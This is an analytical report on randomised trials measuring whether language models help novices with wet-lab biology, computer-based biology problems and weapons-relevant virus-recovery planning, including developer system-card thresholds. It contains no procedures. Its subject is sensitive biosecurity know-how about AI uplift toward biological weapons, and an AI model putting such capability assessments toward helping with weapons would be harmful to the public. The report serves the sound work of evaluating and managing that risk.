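| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
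| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with models and five without them completed the core tasks, a risk ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). With two more successes, the group with models would have had the higher completion rate.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between people with and without models on any single task when they counted all participants. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059), and people with models also finished it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded at cell culture with models and 62.5% without them (p = 0.025). That p-value overstates the evidence, because the researchers tested several tasks and did not control who kept attending.

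Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the model arm for 21 of them. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so these 21 results are not independent. In an analysis they chose after seeing the data, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that models raise the chance of success at a typical task about 1.4-fold (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The models probably helped a little, but the trial can't establish that.

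The trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to detect a modest effect on its primary outcome. They had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without them. At the control arm's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result is much stronger evidence against a large effect. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to forecast the result, including biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a good forecasting record. The median forecasts were 27% with models and 12% without them. Virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 40% and 30%.

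### How the novices used the models

People in the model arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, which might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them increasingly believed that they were missing out.

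Hong and colleagues suggest that videos may convey manual techniques better than text, and that participants may have lacked the skill to get good answers. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the cloning task and found that the models had also often given wrong advice. Before the hands-on part of this task, participants had to make some design choices that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model arm as getting past the main choice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had made workable choices in their last attempt.

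Twelve people in the model arm completed the cloning task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of the 29 who made workable choices. Manual skill was therefore less of an obstacle than it had seemed, though 17 of those 29 still failed. If all 60 people who requested materials had made workable choices and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work.

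### Large gains at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that required no laboratory work. They report that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in the two groups. Accuracy still rose substantially, by 12 percentage points from about 5% to just over 17%, making it roughly 3.4 times as high.

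On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. On a virology test, for instance, the novices averaged 27.7% and the experts averaged 22.2%. But the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On one set of questions, the best model scored 60.5%, while novices using models averaged 42.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, Zhang and colleagues found that novices using models did better than the models alone. They suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on this exam. However, some participants had found the exam's questions online, which may explain part of their advantage.

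The trial also relied on few people. Ten participants without a science background did the written and multiple-choice sets, alternating between working with and without models, so the results for the written questions depend heavily on how those ten happened to work. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one of the longer coding tasks.

### Why the results differ

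Access to several models can't explain the gap between the two trials, because participants in both could choose among several from mid-2025. Safeguards can't explain it either, because the safety classifiers were off in the laboratory trial, while the models' safeguards stayed on in the computer trial.

The laboratory novices had more time, up to 156 hours in total, compared with at most 13 hours for the longest computer tasks. But laboratory work is slow, and a mistake can waste days. The extra hours might also have let people without models catch up, although in the computer trial their scores hardly improved over time.

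Some of the gap comes from how the studies measured success. Zhang and colleagues averaged scores over many problems, whereas a laboratory participant had to complete three difficult tasks to count as successful. But even for a typical single laboratory task, the estimated gain was 1.4-fold, with an upper limit of 2.62, well below the 3.4-fold gain on the computer-based problems.

That leaves the kind of work as the most likely main cause. A novice can copy a model's correct answer in a computer task, but still has to carry it out at the bench. This difference doesn't fully explain the results, because the laboratory participants also lost ground on design choices made at a computer. Models also gave no advantage on one of the eight computer sets (53.4% with them, 58.2% without). Everyone working on that set had received the key scientific paper, so some of the gains on the other sets may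 have come from finding information faster. However, Zhang and colleagues mistakenly left out part of the instructions for that set, which makes its result harder to interpret.

### Does a result from 2025 apply to newer models?

Four leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to METR, and developers have released many more since. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written prompts better. Both improvements matter most to novices, who are least able to spot an error or phrase a technical question.

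The usual reply is that manual skill and troubleshooting limit novices whichever model they use. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* says that skill, rather than knowledge, is often the main barrier for untrained people. Troubleshooting is also still difficult for the models. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave five agents real laboratory records and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge, but a novice wouldn't know which hint to give. The test has only 20 tasks, and each agent tried each task once.

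The reply is too strong if it means better models can never help much. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of novices managed it with the internet alone. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, observes that automated laboratories could also reduce the need for manual skill, though the system Turner discusses still needed human experts to build and maintain it.

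The argument about manual skill hardly applies to cyberattacks, which people carry out at a computer. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a separate randomised trial of cyberattack skills with 157 participants.

The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026. After Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the result, the median forecast was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks, but these forecasters overestimated how much models would help in 2025, so it is hard to know whether 7% is more likely to be too high or too low.

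A repeat of the trial should include a third arm in which novices get correct written instructions but no model. If they fail as often as people with only the internet, manual skill is the main limit and better written advice won't help much. If they do far better, a model that gives reliable advice could help novices substantially. The first trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares to the cost of leading biology benchmarks.

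### Uplift trials in system cards

Developers use smaller trials to help decide what safeguards a new model needs, and report the results in a *system card*, a document describing the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help more capable groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, develop new weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes.

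In one trial, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. Twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people using Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a control group of six people with only the internet. Five plans that Mythos Preview wrote by itself averaged 4.0.

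No participant produced a complete plan, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect one would be hard to carry out. But basing the bar on an average is questionable, because one capable person could do great harm even if most people fail. The best plan written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, close to the bar Anthropic set for the group's average. The trials are also too small to track modest progress. Ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, better than those using Opus 4.6, though they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

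Anthropic did not treat this trial as conclusive. It wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1, and applied strong safeguards to Mythos Preview anyway. It concluded that the model did not reach CB-2, partly because experts found its strategic judgement poor and partly because nobody in a second trial produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, likewise treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

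A developer can also ask whether a release would add to the risk from models that people already have. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices planned with Beam and ten with an existing model, Kimi K3. This is a sensible comparison for a release decision, but it can't show how much either model adds to an internet search. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. However, a trial with ten people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average scores only if that difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, so Beam could have been considerably more helpful than Kimi K3 without the trial showing it.
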